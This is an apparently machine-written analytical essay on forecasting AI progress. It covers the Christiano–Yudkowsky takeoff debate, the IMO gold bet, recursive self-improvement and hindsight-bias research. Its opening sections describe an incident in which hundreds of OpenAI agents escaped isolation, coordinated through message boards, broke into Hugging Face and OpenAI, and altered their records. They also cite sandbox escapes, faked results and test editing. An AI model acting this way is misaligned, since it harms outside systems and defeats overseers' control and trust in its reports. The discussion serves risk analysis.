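OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing, though The Indian Express describes those incidents as smaller. The attack seems to have required weak isolation and agents that were able and inclined to work together to exploit it.

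### What surprised Cotra

Cotra, who has spent years forecasting AI progress, afterwards listed five things she had got very wrong about the incident. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. When she read that agents were leaving notes for one another, she suspected that the account had garbled something ordinary, such as the summaries agents write for themselves. She had also thought that the agents wanted the answer key. She was surprised, too, by how readily agents risked their own tasks to help others and how hard they worked to alter their records.

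Cotra formed these expectations at the start of the investigation in late July, when the break-in was already public, so she was comparing her findings with the public account, not with a forecast made months earlier. Others shared her assumptions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written in July, also described models trying to steal the answers to a test. Her surprise is good evidence that the early accounts were misleading, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack.

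Cotra concluded that the incident was far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case. Six months before, a typical case was one agent editing a test so that it would pass. She wrote that, compared with that, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Lewis's objection to comparisons between models also applies here, because "halfway" requires a scale and nobody has one for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover.

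She revised her view of what agents are inclined to do more than her view of what they can do, because she had already expected their abilities to grow very quickly. She thought another jump of similar size in their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She expected them to be capable of this within about six months, or by the end of February 2027. The date makes this claim more useful, although outsiders would find it hard to detect a successful hidden operation.

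On 29 August 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase) that the findings were "exactly what has been predicted". He thought the agents had cooperated much as decision theory predicts for intelligent agents that reason alike. But he admitted that the findings matched the predictions on more levels at once than he had considered possible. He added that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events as too neat if they had appeared in a story. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, an essay by someone who already regarded the attack as a clear warning, also calls the investigators' findings "even more worrying than I’d guessed".

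Some of the behaviors involved were publicly known before July. In May, METR published a study of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included sandbox escapes, faked results and attempted cover-ups. The study gave readers good reason to expect more escapes, but much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in one.

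### Compared with Moltbook

| | Moltbook | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents taking part | About 185,000 in eight months | About 1,200 in less than a week |
| How they arrived | Mostly sent by their owners | Found the board themselves |
| Common aim | None | Passing the same test |
| Joint work | Most projects attracted only their founder | Hundreds of agents worked on shared projects |
| Main effect outside the network | Publicity, and new risks to owners' data | Break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI |

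OpenAI's network was much smaller than Moltbook but had much larger effects, so the number of agents is a poor guide to what a network can do. A shared goal seems to have mattered more. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reports that Moltbook's founder told The Verge an agent would most likely hear of the site from its owner. Once there, the agent had no particular task to finish. At OpenAI, every agent stuck on an impossible task had the same goal, and one agent's discovery could help them all.

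Scott Alexander had blamed Moltbook's abandoned projects on the agents' short time horizons. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents did better, since some of them ran for days. But it can't be the full explanation, because the short-lived agents on the public wiki in June had also cooperated.

Moltbook should have raised a forecaster's probability of the July attack only slightly, if at all. By Bayes' rule,

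new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the attack is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not).

Suppose a forecaster in January gave a 2% chance that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organize an attack on an outside company during 2026. Moltbook then showed that agents would use a shared page and could be influenced by text from strangers, which made such an attack somewhat more plausible. But their conversations were shallow and their projects mostly failed, which was evidence against effective cooperation. If the forecaster judged the evidence from Moltbook as a whole to be 1.5 times as likely in a world where the attack was coming as in one where it wasn't, the probability would rise to 3%. Even a ratio of 3 would raise it to less than 6%.

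The staff who saw agents exchanging notes at OpenAI in late May had much stronger evidence, because those agents were supposed to be isolated and nobody had told them to communicate. If such an exchange was 20 times as likely if the attack was coming as if it wasn't, the same 2% would become 29%. The ratios are invented, but it's hard to think of reasonable ones that would make Moltbook the more informative warning.

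## Forecasting from trends, and the case for expecting breaks

Most forecasters don't have access to AI companies' internal information, so they have to work from public trends. Paul Christiano, who used to lead AI safety research at OpenAI, expects those trends to give warning before AI transforms the world, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not. They argued about it online in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the first transcript that November. The debate also led them to put probabilities on one question that has since been resolved.

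### Christiano's case for a visible build-up

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano notes that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and argues that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If a system could transform the economy in a year, somebody would probably have had a system a little earlier that could transform it in three or four years, and companies would already be using it. People would see the effects building up, and investors would pour money into the field before the most powerful systems existed. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

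His test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At recent rates of 3 or 4%, doubling takes around twenty years. If successive doublings took eight years, four, two and one, the four-year doubling would begin six years before the one-year doubling, so people would have time to react.

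Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for past exceptions to this kind of pattern. One candidate is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. Growth sped up then, even though world output had probably not doubled in the previous 24,000 years. Records from that time are sparse, so this is weak evidence that the economy can skip a stage.

The debate can make Christiano sound more confident than he is. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticizes part of his argument, points out that even his "slow" takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view.

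### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a break is the step from other apes to humans. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design, but they have made no progress towards a space programme. Evolution selected human brains for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet people can also build nuclear reactors. There was time for only a few genetic changes, so Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to a brain can unlock abilities in many fields at once. An AI developer might stumble on a similar addition.

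Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, and that what people now admire about human intelligence was largely a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so they should find useful intermediate versions. Yudkowsky answers that this only explains away one piece of evidence for jumps and gives no positive reason to expect smooth progress.

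They also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano suspected that size accounted for most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans, and pointed out that brains had already been growing unusually fast among primates and birds. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have much larger brains than people do. If size were enough, he argued, large animals should have become intelligent long ago, because a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden for them. Neither had a calculation that could settle the question.

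AI Impacts takes the same comparison seriously as a reason to expect a jump in AI, but the comparison is a single case. Christiano's reply seems right for abilities that developers are trying to improve and sell, but it is less reassuring about side effects. OpenAI wanted persistent agents that worked well with others, but it wasn't trying to improve their ability to organize a break-in, and there was no market for a weaker version of that ability.

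### Smooth curves and uneven effects

Yudkowsky accepts that some underlying quantity is nearly always continuous, but denies that the effects must therefore be continuous. He says a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is economically almost worthless. An AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave well, but would lose that reason once it could conceal everything. A small gain in ability could therefore change the AI's behaviour completely, while a graph of benchmark scores would show nothing unusual.

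Christiano proposes measuring usefulness directly, for example by how much people would pay for a system's work. He expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly wherever many well-funded groups are competing, because they will already have found the easy improvements. He expects large jumps mainly in neglected areas, when a big laboratory takes over a problem from a few hobbyists.

He thought this was what had happened with Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By Christiano's reckoning, the version that DeepMind described in 2017 was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is

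3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend.

Some of the lead came from extra computing power, and the rating method probably exaggerated it, but other adjustments increased it. Christiano's best guess was about ten years of progress, just enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. He didn't think this counted for much against his view, because hardly anyone had been spending money on Go.

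If this explanation is right, jumps should become smaller as investment grows. The modest leads in METR's time horizons since 2025 are consistent with that. But Yudkowsky warns that a field can spend enormous sums in slightly the wrong place. When the Wright brothers flew, the world was already investing heavily in ways to travel, but very little of the money was going into aeroplanes.

### Choosing the trend line afterwards

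Yudkowsky also argued that people who call an event predictable often find the right trend line only after they know the outcome. He gave the example of Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher whose 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that a humanlike mind would need a computer that could perform 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

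One trend therefore gave two dates for human-level AI, about twenty years apart. Yudkowsky read Moravec's book as pointing to 2010, which would make the forecast wrong, while Christiano read it as pointing to about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. The curve for computing power doesn't determine which machine to base the forecast on, so a later reader can pick whichever date looks better.

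Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Go. He remembered good forecasters giving AlphaGo about a 20% chance of winning its 2016 match, and he remembered nobody in the field announcing a year ahead that programs were about to beat the professionals. Christiano replied that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it to fit the result. This answers the charge of choosing the data in hindsight, but the graph would count as a forecast only if someone had extended it and named a date.

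In a more general reply, Christiano offered to forecast almost any quantity by extending its trend, and invited Yudkowsky to choose one and bet against him. He argued that if Yudkowsky's way of thinking was better, it should win some bet before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said he didn't know numbers of that kind. He expected something to rise above its trend but couldn't say what, and for most short-term questions he would use the same trends as everyone else.

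Yudkowsky is right that an explanation produced after the event deserves little credit. But past surprises favour his view over Christiano's only if he expected them and Christiano didn't, and he can't claim that if the two views make almost the same predictions until the final break.

Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly bet on Codex, then a new AI coding tool from OpenAI. Christiano suggested that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two. Four years of doubling would turn $10 million into $160 million, but Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, so the market had grown much faster than Christiano suggested. A smooth curve that slightly more than tripled each year would also have gone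 from $10 million to $1 billion in four years, but that curve is easy to choose in hindsight.

### The Olympiad forecast

The one clear disagreement they found concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, the best school students work on six very hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal within the time limits in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

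Yudkowsky and Christiano had to work out the wording. Yudkowsky had been talking about the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano preferred to require a system built before that year's contest, as he explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. An existing challenge also required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest began, but Yudkowsky objected that this could make the answer "no" even if the ability existed.

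Christiano separately forecast a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and gave a rule for identifying it. It would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, and came within a point of gold, although they took up to three days over some problems. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the rule the hardest problem was problem 3, which the systems failed to solve.

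In July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet or other tools, and proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result marked by the contest's own graders. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold, and neither solved problem 6, the hardest problem under Christiano's rule. The market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's agreement. The answer would have been "no" under the older challenge's rule, because neither company had published its system's code.

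To see how far this should shift anyone's opinion of the two forecasters, divide the probability each gave to what happened:

likelihood ratio = 16% ÷ 8% = 2.

The odds in Yudkowsky's favour should therefore double. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 84% ÷ 92%, or about 0.91, and the odds would have moved slightly towards Christiano.

| Starting confidence in Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's | After a gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
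|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Someone who began undecided would need more than four independent results like this one to become 95% confident. Even doubling the odds is probably too much, because that would be right only if the two probabilities came straight from the two theories of progress, and neither man had thought about the question for long. One commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would move an undecided person only from 50% to 51%, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

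Christiano had also explained in advance why the question was a poor test of their main disagreement. Few people had worked on programs that prove theorems, so there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the work had little economic value. Still, he expected a gold medal to raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. That increase multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the credit he offered Yudkowsky.

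The result surprised both of them. Traders on the play-money market, which opened soon after the forecasts appeared, did better, judging by one commenter who reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. People who spend their time thinking about AI's largest effects may have no advantage in forecasting a particular contest.

### Panels that were too slow, and a scenario that was too fast

Larger groups had been further off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the average probability given to what actually happened was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among the specialists.

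A later survey by the institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a strong team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. They typically expected this around 2030 or later, but a test in April 2025, a few months after the survey began, suggested that OpenAI's o3 could already match such a team.

These panels made the same kind of error repeatedly, so a forecaster who consults one on AI benchmarks should probably assume earlier dates than it gives. This correction may not apply to other questions, because researchers build benchmarks for abilities that seem within reach and developers then compete to improve their scores. A panel could predict benchmark results far too late and still be right about jobs or economic growth. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use good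 recent results to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

*AI 2027* made the opposite error. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published this scenario, in which AI companies automate their own research and AI far surpasses people by around the end of 2027, in April 2025. They predicted that coding agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025. The best published scores were about 75% in early August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 81% in November.

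In February 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable ones had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the descriptive ones to be on track. At that pace, the 33 months between publication and the end of 2027 would become about 51, and the scenario would end in mid-2029. This adjustment is crude because most of the scenario's progress comes from AI speeding up research in 2027, and the 2025 results are little help in estimating how large that effect will be.

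Christiano and Yudkowsky also made smaller predictions that now look wrong. Christiano expected Nvidia, which designs the chips used for most AI, to lose ground to other AI-related companies as competitors reduced its profit margins. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky thought it close to impossible, on his model, for AI to attract trillions of dollars of investment before the final break. Large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2025, so on that point events have moved closer to Christiano's view.

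### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for a future break is that AI could speed up AI research. Faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research further, and progress would keep accelerating. People call this recursive self-improvement.

Whether it happens depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement speeds up research, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. In plain terms, progress accelerates without any extra people or money if

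speed-up in research from one improvement > increase in the work needed for the next.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles its research speed. The table shows how long each doubling would take in three cases, which differ in how much the work required grows from one doubling to the next. The first doubling takes 12 months in all three.

| Doubling | Work grows 1.5 times (months) | Work grows 2 times (months) | Work grows 2.5 times (months) |
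|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6.8 | 12 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12 | 23.4 |

When the work grows by a factor of 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into four years. Something the model leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a physical limit, would have to prevent this. At a factor of 2.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so automating research is not enough to cause an explosion.

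Yudkowsky compares the boundary between these cases to a nuclear pile. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction can grow without limit. He concludes that an AI mediocre at improving itself might precede a very good one by only a month, or even an hour.

The comparison shows that self-improvement can have a threshold, but not that crossing it would be sudden. A nuclear reaction can run away quickly because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while training a new generation of AI takes months. If the work in the table grew by a factor of 1.9, just inside the accelerating range, it would take ten doublings, or eight years, for the doubling time to fall from 12 months to about seven. For a break to be fast, progress must be far past the threshold or research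 cycles must be very short.

Christiano expects the handover itself to be gradual, because before AI can improve itself without help, people and AI together will be making faster progress than people could alone. In one of his examples, doublings take a year each until AI takes over, then six months, then three. That is still extremely fast, but the rate doesn't jump at the handover.

Researchers don't agree on what "recursive self-improvement" covers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, appeared by July 2026 and presents a series of simple models of the feedback. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine complain that people's very different definitions have caused a lot of confusion. Any company whose AI helps write its research code already has some feedback of this kind, but it is a much larger claim that the feedback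 is strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

The best public evidence that the feedback has begun comes from Anthropic, where METR attributed most of a near-doubling in the rate of progress to the company's use of AI in research. But an increase of this size could also be a one-time gain. Suppose researchers once spent half their time coding and half waiting for experiments. If AI made coding eight times faster, research would go 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double its speed. Progress would then continue at the new rate without speeding up further.

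To tell a one-time gain from self-sustaining growth, researchers would have to check whether the rate keeps rising. A growing lead over the old trend isn't enough, because any steeper straight line would produce one. Part of the growth must also come from AI rather than from more staff and chips, which a company can't multiply indefinitely.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Ramez Naam, who argues that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. If he is right, people still have to choose the questions, judge the results and connect the pieces, and the time this takes would limit the speed of research. His argument is strong against the claim that a longer time horizon proves AI can do research alone, but weaker against METR's findings at Anthropic, because AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. It also describes current systems,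 and OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents were becoming more successful at real research tasks during 2026.

The feedback argument is therefore a good reason to give some probability to a break that doesn't appear in any existing trend. It isn't enough to predict when such a break would happen, because nobody has reliable estimates of how quickly the remaining ideas are getting harder to find or how much of the work AI can take over.

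### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a leap in capabilities would have gradual effects. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and adopting those products, which involves changes in how people and organizations work. Hospitals, courts and factories can't reorganize as quickly as laboratories can develop new methods.

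Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For decades after the first power stations opened, factories gained little from electric motors, because owners simply put them where the steam engines had been. Productivity rose once owners redesigned whole buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also question how fast people are taking up AI today, citing a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but many used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

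Coding agents fit this account quite well, because companies that used them wrote more code without releasing noticeably more software. ChatGPT fits less well because it reached a mass audience within weeks, though trying it on a free web page is much easier than reorganizing a business around it.

Yudkowsky also expects slow adoption, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks regulators and cautious institutions will keep AI's economic effects small, so the economy will look fairly normal right up until a system can get around them. Christiano answered that factories, data centres and chip production face fewer obstacles than housing or medicine, and that rapid growth could begin there.

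Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works best for effects that depend on people choosing to use AI. They think companies can handle much of the remaining danger with familiar precautions, such as limiting what a system may access. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack doesn't refute that view. But Hugging Face had not adopted those agents, and the attack didn't require any business to reorganize. Christiano's test would not have warned of it either, because world output was growing at its normal rate.

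## Why surprises look obvious afterwards

Yudkowsky complained that people often find the right trend line only once they know what happened. This is a case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after it has happened than it was. Psychologists can measure the bias because, unlike historians, they can tell some people the outcome and hide it from others.

### The first experiments

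Baruch Fischhoff designed the first direct tests as part of his doctorate in Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), he gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave fighters on ground that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after several defeats.

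The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. The other four groups also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the real one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

| Outcome | Average estimate by readers who knew no outcome | Average estimate by readers who believed this one had happened |
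|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, and ran two of the four stories twice. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

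Higher estimates could be reasonable, because the students might have learned something from the outcome. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked people to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, almost as much as before. The effect appeared in 13 of 16 comparisons. It was weakest for the Gurkha story, the best known of the four, which accounted for two of the three exceptions.

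In a third experiment, people who knew an outcome guessed the answers of students who didn't, and overestimated them by 8.7 points on average. A reader who knows about the July attack could make the same error when judging the OpenAI staff who saw agents using a message board in late May. The reader will tend to assume that the attack was easier for the staff to foresee than it was.

### Misremembered forecasts

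People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each trip, the students estimated the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the trip, they unexpectedly had to recall their estimates, and then say which events they thought had happened.

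If the students' memory errors had been random, about half of the students would have mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had, and about half lower ones. Two weeks after making their forecasts, 67% mostly remembered giving higher probabilities to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, which could easily be chance.

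The students later reported that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. The forecasts they remembered making contained very few such surprises, so they had lost the evidence that they were too confident that unlikely events wouldn't happen.

Fischhoff and Beyth give an example of how misremembering a forecast can do harm. Someone gives an event a 30% chance, but after it happens they remember having said 50%. They resolve to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and so are unprepared the next time an event with a 30% chance happens.

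### How large the bias is

Two teams have combined the results of many such experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, covered 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

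These results are closer than they look. For two groups of equal size, the correlation r is

r = d ÷ √(d² + 4),

so a d of 0.39 is the same as a correlation of about 0.19. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. The average may therefore overstate the bias for real events.

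Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias among 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives the effect size as d = 0.60. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (d = 0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT lists another failed replication, from 2024, but its summary is so similar to Seda and colleagues' study that it may describe the same project.

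Many studies have found hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but it is usually modest. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, claims that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was, which overstates the effect found in the average experiment. If hindsight doubled the odds people gave an event, a 30% chance would become 46%, but a 2% chance would become only about 4%. The least likely outcome in Fischhoff's first experiment started at 6.3%, so his results may not apply to much rarer events. Still, when someone says an event once given a 2% chance was obvious, the bias measured in laboratories is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The person may never have thought about the event beforehand, or may be relying on facts learned only later.

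### Three kinds of "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides the bias into three levels. The remarks in the table are invented.

| Level | What someone might say about AI agents | What the speaker overrates |
|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said in January that agents would be working together by the summer." | How close their own forecast was |
| Inevitability | "Once agents could leave each other notes, they were bound to form a network." | How likely the event was |
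| Foreseeability | "I knew they would end up attacking somebody." | Their own ability to predict it |

An old email or forecast can disprove the claim about January, but the other two claims are harder to check. They are also easy to confuse, but an event can be very likely without anyone being able to know it. For example, OpenAI's agents soon replaced the message board the company had erased, which is some evidence that a network was likely to form. It doesn't show that an outsider could have foreseen one, because the public knew nothing about either board.

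Roese and Vohs think the levels build on one another. Someone who believes they knew what would happen usually also believes it had to happen, but the reverse need not be true. They admit there is little evidence yet for this exact arrangement.

### How a surprise comes to look obvious

One cause of the bias is our habit of explaining events with stories. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the stronger the bias. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people looking back consider only the causes that lead to what happened, although they can see many possible causes and outcomes when they look ahead. In one variation on the Gurkha experiment, readers learned that an unexpected downpour had changed the course of the fighting. They showed no hindsight bias, presumably because the rain could have helped either side.

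Knowing an outcome also makes it easier to recall clues that fit. Fischhoff asked his readers to rate the importance of each fact in the account on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated the British officers' learning caution at 5.78 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. The importance readers saw in the same fact therefore depended on how they thought the war had ended.

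When an explanation comes to mind easily, people also tend to think the outcome was more certain. Roese and Vohs describe experiments in which people had to list either two or ten explanations for an outcome. Those who listed two, which is easy, thought the outcome more foreseeable than those who struggled to find ten. Clear pictures can have a similar effect. In one study of a road accident, showing people a computer animation instead of text and a diagram more than doubled hindsight bias. A tidy graph of AI progress might do the same, though that study didn't test graphs.

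Self-regard also contributes to hindsight bias. Bystanders can feel clever by deciding that they saw an event coming, and they lose nothing by it. Roese and Vohs also think that people feel threatened by the idea that much of what happens is due to chance, and that hindsight bias makes the world seem more orderly.

People may remember how their opinion changed but get the dates wrong. In an experiment Roese helped run, people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, then tried to recreate their estimates once they knew the ending. They remembered quite well how their estimates had changed, but placed all the changes too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so we can't be sure the same thing happens over months. If it does, a programmer who came to trust coding agents in January might sincerely remember trusting them in November.

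An outcome that remains surprising may have the opposite effect. Roese and Vohs conclude that surprise strengthens hindsight bias only if people find a good explanation for the outcome. Without one, they may still think that nobody could have guessed it. Fischhoff and Beyth saw a hint of a reversal in one group of students. About 60% of them mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened. Nixon's trips had produced less than many observers expected, so the students may have remembered being surprised. However, the reversal was small enough to be due to chance.

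This could help explain why Moltbook's strangeness faded so quickly. An AI religion about lobsters is hard to predict, but once someone points out that the agents had learned from Reddit threads and science fiction, it seems like the sort of thing they would write. The explanation may be correct and still make us overestimate our foresight, because it would have worked almost as well for a religion about octopuses.

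### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the same problem in her 1962 book on why Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the United States. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote in a passage that Fischhoff quotes. Before the attack, the signals that pointed to it had been ambiguous and mixed with many others that turned out to mean nothing. In *Hindsight bias*, a later reflection on his research, Fischhoff says her book strongly influenced him. He credits it with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals buried in noise.

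Suppose an AI company's monitors flag 500 unusual incidents in a year, and five of them are early signs of a serious attack. An investigator who knows about the attack can pick out the five and ask how anyone could have missed them. But an employee who checked one flagged incident at random before the attack had a 1% chance of seeing one of the five.

This defence fails if the important signals stood out at the time. If only 20 of the 500 incidents involved supposedly isolated agents sending each other messages, and all five early signs of the attack were among those 20, an employee who looked into one of the 20 had a 25% chance of finding one. To judge the employees fairly, an investigator has to count both the real warnings and the false alarms that looked just as bad.

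Wohlstetter concluded that people have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. Fischhoff likewise thought it unfair and self-defeating to blame individuals for errors in an unreliable system without trying to improve it. For AI companies, this is a reason to build isolation that still works when staff misread an alert, though it doesn't excuse every misreading.

### Bias and learning

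An outcome is evidence, so people should change their minds when they learn it. Fischhoff and Beyth use the example of drawing balls from an urn that contains an unknown mixture of red and blue, returning each ball after drawing it. The first four are two red and two blue, so you give the next one a 50% chance of being blue. If it is blue, and every mixture seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the sixth ball will be blue is 4/7, or about 57%. The estimate rises because you have learned something about the urn, but 50% was still the right forecast for the fifth ball.

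The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose that in January a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that agents cooperate readily and an 80% chance that they mostly keep to themselves. She puts the probability of a joint attack that year at 30% if they cooperate readily and 1% if they don't. Her overall forecast is

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%.

The attack happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that agents cooperate readily rises from 20% to 0.06 ÷ 0.068, or 88%. If nothing else changes, her forecast of another such attack in the following year should be

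0.88 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.01 = about 27%.

The increase from 6.8% to 27% is ordinary learning. If she now thinks she said 27% in January, or should have, that is hindsight bias, because she could get that number only by using the attack as evidence. She would also be wrong to call the attack inevitable, because even if she had known for certain that agents cooperate readily, she would have given the attack only a 30% chance.

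She could still have made a mistake in January. Perhaps there was already good evidence that agents cooperate, and 20% was too low. But a critic would have to show this using evidence that was available in January.

Some of the bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated the populations of countries and then learned some of the true figures. Learning these figures improved their estimates for new countries, but also caused hindsight bias about their earlier estimates, even for countries whose true figures they had not seen. They seem to have used the new knowledge to reconstruct their old answers.

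### Calling an event unforeseeable

The opposite mistake is to say that nobody could have seen an event coming, even though a better forecaster would have given it a substantial probability. Roese and Vohs suggest that people are most likely to say this about a bad outcome when they felt in control of it, because saying so relieves them of blame. People who only watched are more likely to say they knew it would happen. For example, Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters showed more hindsight bias about his defeat in Israel's 1999 election than his opponents did.

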